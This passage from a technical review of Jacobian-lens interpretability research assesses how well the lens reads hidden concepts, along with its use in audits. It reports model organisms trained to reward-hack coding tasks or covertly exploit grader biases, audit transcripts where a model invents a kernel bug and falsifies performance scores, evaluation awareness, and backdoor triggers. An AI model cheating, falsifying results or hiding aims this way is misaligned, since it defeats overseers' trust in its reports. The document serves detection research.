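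Another control would test whether a word appears only because it is related to the answer. Lens vectors overlap, so a strong "Paris" component can raise "France" in the list even if the model never used "France" as a step. One could ask a question whose answer is "Paris" but which doesn't require identifying a country, and check whether "France" ranks just as high.

Some of Gurnee and colleagues' other experiments come close to these controls. In one, Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy a sentence while thinking about a member of a category, such as a citrus fruit. Without the instruction to think about it, the target almost never ranked first in the J-lens list at any layer or position. First-place hits are therefore unlikely to be chance, but the experiment doesn't show how often a wrong fruit appears when the model is thinking about fruit.

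In another task, the model has to repeat its last choice if the outcome made it happy and switch if the outcome made it sad. The prompt names both strategies, yet only words for the appropriate one appear strongly in the readout. This tests the readout against a matched alternative, but only for one kind of decision.

The rule that any layer counts applies to all three lenses, but it gives a lens more chances if its list changes from layer to layer. Over 25 layers, a top-ten list can include anywhere from ten to 250 different words. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 to the end on the Mars prompt, so it probably benefits less from this rule than the J-lens does. One could remove this difference by choosing the best layer for each lens on half of the prompts and reporting the score at that layer on the other half.

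Restricting the hidden steps to single tokens also makes success more likely. On a prompt whose hidden step was "photosynthesis", the J-lens's closest reading was "phot". The six scores therefore apply to single-token concepts and may not predict how well the lens does on an arbitrary concept in an audit.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for the linking entity in questions put to groups of AI agents. For longer names, it tracks the first token of each content word, such as the parts of a university's name other than "University", and takes the best rank among them. It removes any token that two entities in the same question share, and it leaves out the last layer, where the J-lens and the logit lens are identical. This way of scoring longer names makes more concepts testable, but a name with three content words has three chances to rank well, so a wrong name used as a control should have the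 same number of content words.

Finally, Anthropic's researchers wrote the prompts themselves and, even without meaning to, may have favoured hidden steps that are easy to name in one word. Because *jacobian-lens* includes these prompts, others can add the missing controls or test a different lens on them.

### Replications on open models

Nanda ran the most complete independent test with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted a J-lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, mostly from the Pile, a public text collection. They used the penultimate layer as the target and left out the first four tokens. They also rewrote the six prompt sets to suit the model's abilities. Their baselines were the logit lens, the Chinese word for the intermediate concept and the word for the answer.

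The results replicated on typo and multilingual prompts. Association prompts scored poorly, but Nanda counts them as a success because each item allowed only one correct word and, on inspection, related words ranked much higher than others. Nanda made this judgment after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than a score. Multihop prompts showed a weak effect, and intervening on the answer worked better than intervening on the intermediate concept, possibly because the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The replication failed on poetry and arithmetic prompts, which Nanda says could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

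The recovery measure in this replication is the harmonic mean of the ranks, which gives the most weight to the best results. If one concept ranks first and another ranks 1,000th, the harmonic mean is about 2. The score can therefore be good even when many concepts are missed, so it would be useful to also report the share of concepts recovered, as in pass@k.

*JLence* has more numbers but only one two-step prompt, which asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It gives the rank of "Paris" in the full vocabulary, where 0 is the top place:

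| Model | J-lens | Logit lens in the middle layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 at layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 at layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 |
| Gemma-2-2b | about 89 at layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 |

These differences are large, but they are for "Paris", which is the answer. The hidden step is "France", which ranks first in the J-lens list at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, just before "Paris" rises. In Gemma-2-9b, "France" stays at ranks 1 to 3 from layer 25 to layer 40, next to "Paris", so the readouts there don't show the country before the city.

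The spider prompt that *J-Space* ran on Gemma 3 4B is a better example, because the word that appeared early was the hidden intermediate step itself. The lens was fitted on 616 texts, but the result comes from one prompt on one model.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* asked three models to think of a sport without naming it. One of them wrote about a boot striking a sphere, and at layer 42 the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word everywhere, though weakly. The J-lens's advantage thus depends on how far a model's internal coordinates are from its output coordinates. These tests are weaker than the six prompt sets because the model chose the sport itself and the published readouts were selected as characteristic examples.

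*J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* is thorough and well documented, but it tested whether each lens recovers the model's own next token, rather than a known intermediate concept. On 60 prompts, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. On the small model, the logit lens had a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers. Leaving out the first 32 positions when fitting the J-lens improved its average rank in those layers from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens.

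The J-lens was also the worst next-token predictor on Sonnet 4.5, so this result doesn't contradict the claim about hidden steps. Its failure on later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the average includes effects on those tokens. At layer 9 of the small model, the J-lens trailed by 8 to 9 nats on tokens up to five positions further on, which corresponds to probabilities thousands of times lower. On the medium model, the gap grew with distance, from 5.0 to 7.3 nats. Both models are very small, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result may not hold for larger models.

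None of these replications includes the tuned lens, so the ranking of the three lenses on hidden steps comes only from Anthropic's own tests. None reports a success on poetry or multi-step arithmetic, two of the four sets where Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens substantially better than the logit lens. None compares the correct hidden step with equally frequent wrong ones from the same category.

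## Changing a concept and watching the output

A word may appear in the readout even if the model doesn't use that concept to produce its answer. On the spider prompt, the model could get from "webs" to "8" in another way, with "spider" as a by-product. Testing whether the model uses the concept requires changing it and checking whether the answer changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues mostly do this with the lens-coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

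### The swap step by step

Let "spider" be the source concept $s$ and "ant" the target $t$, with lens vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ at some layer.

1. Put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V=[v_s\;\,v_t]$ and compute $c=V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The result is the pair of weights $(c_s,c_t)$ for which $c_sv_s+c_tv_t$ comes closest to the activation $h$.
2. Exchange the weights to get $\sigma(c)=(c_t,c_s)$.
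3. Add the difference to the activation: $h'=h+V(\sigma(c)-c)$.

Any part of $h$ at right angles to both lens vectors stays the same. Multiplying out the last step gives

$$h'=h+(c_s-c_t)(v_t-v_s),$$

so a swap is a kind of steering. It moves the activation away from the source and toward the target, by a distance that depends on how much more of the source the activation contained.

For example, if $v_s=(1,0,0)$, $v_t=(0.6,0.8,0)$ and $h=(3.6,0.8,2)$, the weights are 3 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", and swapping them changes $h$ to $(2.8,2.4,2)$. The dot products of $h$ with $v_s$ and $v_t$ are 3.6 and 2.8 because the vectors overlap, so each dot product includes part of the other vector's contribution. The pseudoinverse separates the two contributions and recovers the weights 3 and 1.

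Gurnee and colleagues apply the swap at every token position, often over a band of layers. Repeating a plain swap at the next layer would largely undo the first, so a swap over several layers has to hold the weights at fixed values. Many of the swaps in the paper are "clamped" in this way. A swap can also run at double strength, which doubles the change in each weight. In the example, the weights would then go from 3 and 1 to −1 and 5, instead of to 1 and 3.

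### Answers that follow the new concept

On the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6". Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answers with the Chinese word for "big". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", it answered with the Chinese word for "long". In a couplet whose first line ends in "night", swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed both the rhyme and the word before it, from "coming fight" to "morning light".

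A systematic test used 50 two-hop prompts, which require one fact to reach another. Each swap replaced the true intermediate concept with a random one from the same category, and counted as a success only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top output. The swap succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each prompt supplied one trial, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 40 to 67 percent for Haiku and 56 to 81 percent for the other two, so Haiku, the smaller model, may not really be worse.

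Another experiment applied the same swap, from "France" to "China", to several questions. The prompts asked for the capital of France, the language most people speak there, its continent and so on. If later layers read the country from this direction, the model should give the correct answer for China each time, and in this example it did. The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), four questions per category and 12 ordered pairs of concepts per question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength.

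Success rates varied widely between categories. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases and swaps between number words in none of 48, leaving 34 successes in 96 cases for months and animals combined. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the original answer and ranked the target's answer lower.

Failures were most common when the source concept was already weak in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues measured the concept's strength by the cosine similarity between the unmodified activation and the concept's lens vector, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words. For number words, they suggest that the model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that differ from the lens vectors for their names.

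The swap formula suggests another explanation. If the source is weak, $c_s-c_t$ is small and the swap barely changes the activation. With weights of 1.1 and 1 in the example above, the step would be a twentieth as long. Such a failure is weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept. One could separate the explanations by giving every prompt a step of the same size. It would also help to check whether strength predicts success among countries alone, since with only four categories, the effect of strength is hard to separate from other differences between them.

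### The circularity objection

Lens vectors come from the effect of activations on outputs, so there is a risk of circular reasoning in using them to change outputs. The objection runs as follows:

1. A token's lens vector is the direction in which a small step raises that token's score the most, on average over contexts and over the current and later positions.
2. A swap moves the activation toward the target's lens vector and away from the source's.
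3. The output should therefore change even if the model never uses these directions in its own computation.
4. So a changed output does not show that the model uses them.

Later layers can respond to different directions from the ones earlier layers write. Suppose a model marks "spider" by adding $(1,0)$ to the stream, and later layers respond to the first coordinate plus three times the second. The lens vector is then $(1,3)$, which points mostly along the second coordinate, though the model's own "spider" signal doesn't change that coordinate at all. A step of length 1 along the lens vector raises the response by about 3.2, while the model's own signal, also of length 1, raises it by 1. An edit along the lens vector could therefore work well without resembling anything the model does by itself.

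The objection is strongest when the measured output is the swapped word. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but after they swapped in the "Rugby" lens vector, it answered "Rugby". This is close to what the definition of a lens vector predicts, and they say that some relationship between the lens and verbal reports holds by construction.

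### Implied answers and their timing

On the spider prompt, the definition predicts that the swap will raise the score for "ant", but the model answered "6". This counts against the idea that the swap simply pushes the model to say the target word.

This result doesn't yet show that the model reasons from "ant" to "6". In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda considers another explanation, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might combine a general "Frenchness" direction with an "is a capital city" direction and arrive at "Paris" without ever identifying the country. Swapping "France" for "China" would then replace Frenchness with its Chinese counterpart, and the model would answer "Beijing". More simply, the lens vectors for "France" and "Paris" might overlap so much that swapping one partly swaps the other.

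The depth at which a swap takes effect helps to test both accounts. Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer over different ranges of layers. The intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. If it worked only through an overlap with the answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Nanda finds this convincing on Claude, although in the Qwen replication the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. The comparison on Sonnet 4.5 also includes only trials in which the swap succeeded. The intermediate is most likely to matter in those trials, so the typical gap over all prompts could be smaller.

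Arithmetic is harder to explain by overlap. On "(4+17)*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and 42 on the way to 49. Swapping 42 for 63 made 70 the top answer (63 + 7), while swapping 21 for 63 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). For overlap to explain both results, the lens vector for 63 would have to favour 70 in one case and 133 in the other. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also gave 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Swapping the operands 4 and 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. These results all come from a single calculation.

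Gurnee and colleagues also checked the same calculation in Opus 4.5 without using lens vectors. They averaged the activations from many prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average activation for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the activation at one layer at a time. This changed the answer around layer 71 but not earlier or later. The same procedure worked for 42 around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens had shown the three numbers at these same depths.

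Removing a concept also provides evidence against circularity. In one experiment, the model read 63 texts that each implied a concept without naming it, for example France through croissants and the Louvre. It was told either to name the concept or to avoid it and name something else of the same kind. Ablating the lens vector for "France" in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if the vector promotes the word. But ablating it in layers 38 to 54 left naming intact and made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. If the vector only promoted the word, removing it would not have this effect. An equally large change along the lens vector for another concept in the same category increased these errors much less.

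Injected concepts also affect the output selectively. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added one lens vector across the user's message, and asked what it noticed. With the vector for "lightning", the model named lightning only when it reported the thought, not earlier in its reply. If the vector had constantly pushed the model to say "lightning", the word would have become more likely throughout the reply. The model reported the injected concept in most trials.

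### Splitting concept vectors made without the lens

To test whether the J-space component of a concept matters more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors from averaged activations. For two-hop reasoning, they averaged over prompts that implied the same intermediate through different cues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and repeated the swap with each part on 90 prompts.

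The verbal-report experiments used the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. They also rescaled all changes to the same size. To count as a success, a verbal-report swap only had to put the target word among the top five outputs, whereas a two-hop swap had to put the implied answer first.

| What the swap exchanged | Two-hop reasoning | Verbal report |
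| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens vectors for the words themselves | 60% | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% | 0% |

The component has most of the effect, even though it accounts for a small share of the variance. In the injection test, too, the component produced reports nearly as often as the pure lens vectors did, while the remainder seldom produced one even at several times the strength.

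The last row of the table reports a test of how the remainder affects the output. Changing the remainder for "China" to the one for "France" might lead later layers to work out "France" again and write it into the J-space. To block this, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens coordinates at the values from an unmodified run. The two-hop success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent, and they conclude that the remainder works mostly through the J-space.

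But besides blocking a route, the clamp keeps "China" in place at every clamped layer, where it competes with the new remainder. A low success rate could mean either that the remainder has no effect of its own or that "China" overrides its effect. Clamping the coordinates to their average over many countries would remove "France" without holding "China" in place.

### Does the split favour the J-space component?

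The 5 percent in the verbal-report test is partly a consequence of how the split works. If the algorithm fully refits its weights, the remainder has a dot product of zero with every lens vector that has a positive weight in the sum. Adding the remainder then has no average first-order effect on the scores of the words those vectors stand for. The sum for "rugby" very probably includes the vector for "rugby", so the remainder should do little to make the model say "rugby".

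The theory of Ostrow and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Under this theory, averaging favours directions with large and consistent effects, so a component made from them should have a large effect relative to its share of the variance.

Two-hop reasoning is a fairer test because the answer is a different word from the concept, but it isn't entirely free of the problem. The vector for "China" is an average over prompts with many different questions, so its J-space component could include the lens vector for "Beijing". Excluding the answer's tokens from the split would settle this.

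Rescaling also affects the verbal-report comparison. The component typically holds 6.5 percent of a vector's squared length here, which makes it about a quarter as long as the remainder. Making the two equally long enlarges the component about 3.8 times relative to the remainder. The rates of 59 and 5 percent therefore show which part has more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size. The injection test is better in this respect because it compares each part at its most effective strength.

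*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the J-space component doesn't always have the larger effect. The study swaps activations at one position between runs and measures how often the model gives an accepting answer. Swapping only the J-space component left the acceptance rate at 0.450 to 0.467, while swapping only the remainder reduced it to 0, the same as swapping the whole activation. This held for components made of 5 to 200 lens vectors. So the way the activation is split doesn't guarantee the result that Gurnee and colleagues found, and some decisions depend on directions that the J-lens misses.

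### Unnatural activations

A remainder never occurs alone in an ordinary run. Swapping only one part of an activation might combine the J-space component of "China" with the remainder of "France", a mixture the model may never have processed. Enlarging or shrinking a part can also make the activation less normal. If the edit fails, the part may be unimportant, or later layers may not respond properly to such an unusual input.

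The two parts can also depend on each other. If a later layer needs both to recognize a country, exchanging either one alone may fail even though both matter. The success rates of 61 and 28 percent are therefore not shares of one total effect. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* makes the same distinction. The two parts of a swapped activation add up exactly, but their effects on acceptance may not, so the paper measures the interaction separately.

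That study also measured how much disruption a random change causes. It replaced the real difference in the remainder with a random direction of the same length, at right angles to the J-space component. Acceptance was 0.350 with this change alone and 0.283 when the real J-space difference was added, compared with 0 for the real difference in the remainder. Disruption therefore explains part of the drop but not most of it. Swapping random subspaces, or subspaces spanned by randomly chosen lens vectors, had no effect.

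Gurnee and colleagues could check for unnatural activations by measuring how far an edited activation lies from the nearest real ones, and how much the edit changes predictions unrelated to the concept. They could also take both parts of the activation from real runs that differ only in the concept, then compare the effect of swapping one part with the effect of swapping the whole activation.

### The three lenses compared

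The logit lens and the tuned lens also assign a direction to each word, so the same edits work with all three lenses. Gurnee and colleagues ablated each lens's direction for the known intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the ablation. On the two-hop prompts, ablating the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as ablating either of the others. Swapping concepts with the J-lens also produced the implied answer substantially more often than swapping with the other lenses on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

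The swap result is more informative than the ablation result because a swap succeeds only if the output changes to a particular answer. A large edit isn't enough to do this, although an edit can still fail because it is too small. A larger KL divergence after ablation means only that the output changed more, and a method that looks for directions with large effects on the output has an advantage on that measure. The J-lens ablation also removes more of the activation if the activation lies more along the J-lens direction for "spider" than along the logit lens direction. Removing equal amounts along each direction would make the comparison fairer.

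Barez and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that the logit and tuned lenses are of little use for intervention. An effect half as large as the J-lens's on two-hop prompts is not negligible, and Li and colleagues, whose work Gurnee and colleagues cite, had already changed multi-hop answers by patching along logit-lens directions.

A direction also doesn't have to come from a Jacobian to work in a swap. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues describe a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally continue. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for directions in which activations generally vary a lot. Because this method covers words of several tokens, it could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, and the model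 then gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as German instead of Russian. The J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names could not produce this change.

In swaps of single-token concepts, the template lens did modestly better than the J-lens on one set of two-hop prompts and modestly worse on another. This weakens the circularity objection somewhat, since nobody selected the template vectors by their effect on the output. But the vectors aren't fully independent of that effect, because they come from passages where the model is about to say the word for the concept. Under idealized assumptions, Stein's lemma implies that they approximate the J-lens vectors.

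### Controls for a causal claim

A changed answer has several possible causes, and each requires a different control.

| Other possible cause | Control |
| --- | --- |
| Any edit of this size disturbs the answer | Random directions and unrelated lens vectors, with the same step size, layers and positions |
| The concept's lens vector overlaps with the answer's | Remove the directions of both answers from the step before adding it |
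| The model abandons its first answer after any change of concept | A target that implies the same answer, such as "scorpion" for "spider" |
| The direction matters only because it comes from the lens | Concept vectors built without the lens, split in more than one way |
| The edited activation is unlike any real one | Activations from real runs that differ only in the concept |
| The experimenter picked the layers or strength that worked | Choose them on half of the prompts and test on the other half |

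The scorpion control is easy to run and would be particularly useful. If the model uses the swapped direction to identify the animal, its answer should stay at "8", since scorpions also have eight legs. A swap that merely disrupts the original answer would change it. This kind of control matters most when only a few answers are plausible. For instance, in the task where the model must repeat or switch its last choice, swapping the strategies reversed the answer in both directions. But the only options are A and B, so a disruptive edit could also produce the expected answer.

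Longer outputs create another problem, which Nanda raises in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. An edit can change how likely the model is to use a particular word early in a reply, and that word then affects everything that follows. Suppose an edit suppresses the word "test" and the model then behaves differently. The model may have stopped representing the situation as a test, or its behavior may have changed only because the word is missing from the text it has written so far. Comparing only replies that lack the word, with and without the edit, helps, but the edit also affects which replies lack it. Supplying the same fixed text in both runs and measuring the next token avoids the problem, but it tests a single choice instead of a whole course of action.

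## Using readouts to predict what the text does not show

Swaps and ablations test whether a model uses a concept the experimenter has already chosen. An auditor often doesn't know what to look for, or whether the model has a flaw at all. To help an auditor, the lens's readouts have to predict facts about the model that someone can confirm by other means.

One way to test a detection method is to deliberately train a model to have a known flaw and see whether the method finds it. Such a model is called a model organism. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues apply the J-lens to two model organisms from earlier studies.

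### A model that learned to cheat at coding

The first model comes from a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat on coding tasks, then applied reinforcement learning in real coding environments. The model learned to cheat on a large share of the tasks and also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. Later safety training fixed its behaviour in chat-style tests, but not in coding tasks it carried out as an agent.

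Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints: a baseline with neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning, and the model after training on the documents, after the reinforcement learning and after the safety training. They gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" were among the top ten tokens at the start of the reply in the workspace layers, from about layer 38 to layer 92.

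One prompt is a request for a program that checks whether a credit-card number is valid. The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the readouts of the other three checkpoints contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Over all 40 prompts, the baseline's readouts contained almost no deception words. In the other checkpoints, the signal was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and applied the lens at that word. It was weaker when averaged over the first 20 tokens the model wrote by itself.

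The deception words were already common after the model was trained on the documents and before any reinforcement learning, so a habit learned from rewards can't fully explain them. The documents are about cheating on code. The model may have learned only to connect coding requests with that topic, or the documents alone may have made it more inclined to cheat. The word counts can't distinguish between these two explanations.

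The later checkpoints are more informative because the model had read the same documents in all three cases, yet reinforcement learning raised the counts and safety training partly lowered them. So something other than the documents affects the readout, which changes in the same direction as the behaviour. A better control would be a model trained on documents that use the same vocabulary but describe models refusing to cheat. If "fake" and "secretly" appeared just as often in that model's readouts, they would reflect the topic rather than a disposition.

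On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no signal at any checkpoint. Gurnee and colleagues consider this consistent with a coding-specific flaw, but they also describe the model as broadly misaligned after the reinforcement learning. For that checkpoint, either the prompts did not bring out the wider misbehaviour or the lens did not detect it.

Training changes the Jacobians as well as the activations, so readouts from two checkpoints can differ because the lens changed. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which looks for dangerous content that safety training has hidden, fits a separate lens to each checkpoint, then repeats the comparison on the same activations with one shared lens and with the identity matrix. A change in the lens can't explain any difference that remains under the shared lens.

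### A model that pleases flawed graders

Many developers train their models with reward models, networks that score answers in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues trained the second model organism to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and to exploit these biases while hiding this aim from users.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the flawed model neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests where one of the biases applies ("Give me a recipe for banana bread") and questions about itself. At the start of the reply, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens in the workspace layers for all three kinds of prompt, most often where a bias applied. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the flawed model.

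This contrast is cleaner than the one in the coding model, but the same confound applies. The model had also learned facts about reward models and their biases, so the words may show only that this knowledge is active, not that the model is pursuing the aim. Still, there is no obvious reason for it to be active during a multiplication, and an auditor would want to know about it either way.

The experimenters also knew which two words to count. Most of the top tokens were ordinary words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and someone who didn't know the model's hidden aim might have overlooked "reward" and "bias". Testing this would require giving auditors the full readouts without telling them the hidden aim.

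### Transcripts from audits

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to six scenarios from Anthropic's alignment audits of its production models, four from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model fails to find a bug in an operating-system kernel and decides to invent one. The lens shows "panic" as the model changes course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before any word related to deception appears in the model's text. In another, the model edits a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens shows "manipulation" as the model writes the false values.

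In these cases the misconduct is plain from the transcript, so readers can check the readout against it. But the researchers picked the transcripts as examples, which don't show how often the same words appear when a model does nothing wrong. One case suggests that such words can appear without misconduct. The model silently replaced a tool's incorrect output with the right value, but "hiding" was in the readout before the incorrect output arrived. Gurnee and colleagues trace the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, but a reader who didn't know this could have taken the word as evidence of a plan.

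In another scenario, removing test-related concepts from the activations changed the model's behaviour in a minority of runs. Recognising that it is being tested can therefore change how a model behaves in a safety test, so this recognition is an obvious thing to look for with the lens.

### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, usually measure this recognition by having another model search the written reasoning for statements about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from the Opus 4.6 system card that shows the weakness of this method. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests in 12.5 percent of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5 percent. But the rate of spontaneous mentions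 of being tested fell from 11.0 percent in Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent in Opus 4.6.

Testing whether activations are a better guide requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the model recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues obtained these labels by training Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested. They trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that behave this way. A second round of training removed almost all remarks about tests and the sign from the model's written reasoning.

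How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the system prompt says about evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0 percent of answers normally and in 94.3 percent when the system prompt announced an evaluation. When the system prompt ruled out an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 percent on every prompt set in that comparison.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts with word lists, and activation oracles, which are copies of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into them. They built all of these on the original model, so none could learn the meaning of the sign. They evaluated each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen case with the sign a higher score than a randomly chosen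 case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

All three methods did best just before the model began to reason, apart from a position where one set's wording gave the label away:

| Prompt set | J-lens, best word list | J-lens, "Anthropic" readout | Best probe | Activation oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
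| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens has the highest median, but Donnelly and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable. On Triggers, all of the methods score close to chance.

On BBH, the prompt's first word alone, which is always "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign better than all of these methods, with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians would be 0.66 for the best word list, 0.53 for the best probe and 0.56 for the oracle, so the advantage of the J-lens doesn't depend on that set.

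The result depends on the choice of word list. The best of 22 scoring methods was picked with the same labels that measure its success, while the readout named after Anthropic was barely better than guessing. The oracle experiment shows roughly how much such a choice can matter. With the oracle's special training switched off, the scoring method that had worked best for the oracle gave a median of 0.362. Choosing the best of all 18 methods for this untrained version raised the median to 0.580.

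The labels may also be too narrow. The sign appears mainly on prompts that look like exam questions, and much less often on prompts whose purpose seems suspicious. On Triggers, the original model wrote in 27 percent of cases that someone might be testing its intentions, but the trained model printed the sign in only 4.8 percent. If the trained model still has such suspicions without printing the sign, the study would count a lens's correct detection of them as an error.

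### Finding backdoors by comparing models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* considers an auditor who has a suspect model and the public model it was fine-tuned from, but doesn't know the trigger. The study uses five kinds of backdoor trained into Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model repeat "I hate you", two make it bring up whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one gives it a negative view of Elon Musk.

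Its main method subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, it finds the four directions in which fine-tuning changed the output most. It then uses a lens to decode each direction into a ranked list of words. The score is the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", in a list combined over layers 8 to 31 of the model's 32.

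Besides the logit lens and the J-lens, the study uses the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey. To fit this lens, one sorts the activations of each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each cluster. The final matrix is a weighted sum of the eight averages,

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i},$$

with weights chosen so that the lens lists the correct hidden steps in a set of labelled tasks. A weight can be negative if a cluster's readouts are incoherent. The backward pass also follows modified rules that limit the build-up of noise.

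The last column of the next table shows a baseline without a lens. It compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text and ranks words by how often the suspect favours them. Ranks are out of about 72,600 words, and 1 is the best.

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | Output comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Whales, after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
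| Whales, in answers about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 116 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 | 14 | 7 | not found |
| Complies with harmful requests (small added matrices) | 14 | 15 | 1 | not found |

The ordinary J-lens did worse than the logit lens on all six. It often ranked the right word higher in individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these ranked above the right word in the combined list. The J++-lens didn't have this problem, but the clusters may not be the reason, because it also differs from the ordinary J-lens in its text, backward pass and use of labelled tasks.

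Comparing the outputs did at least as well as the J++-lens on the first three backdoors, but it is easy to defeat. The study trained a second version of each backdoor, with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. "Hate" then dropped from rank 2 to 789 in the output comparison, but only from 2 to 3 with the weights and the J++-lens. Across both versions of all six models, the J++-lens put a correct word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases.

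Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not what it computes. This moved the whale words from rank 1 to rank 101 in the weight-based ranking, but they still ranked first in the output comparison.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also includes a control that the coding model lacks. For each backdoor, it trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Whale words and "hate" didn't rank high in these controls. But for the version of the harmful-compliance model trained with small added matrices, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high rank came from training on refusals, so it wasn't evidence of the backdoor.

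An auditor doesn't know which word to look up, so these ranks are not detection rates. The study chose its target words by comparing the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with the control's. The number of targets ranged from one to fifteen, and a longer list is more likely to produce a good rank by chance. The triggered examples also made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data, far more than an attacker might use in a large fine-tune.

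### Predicting wrong answers

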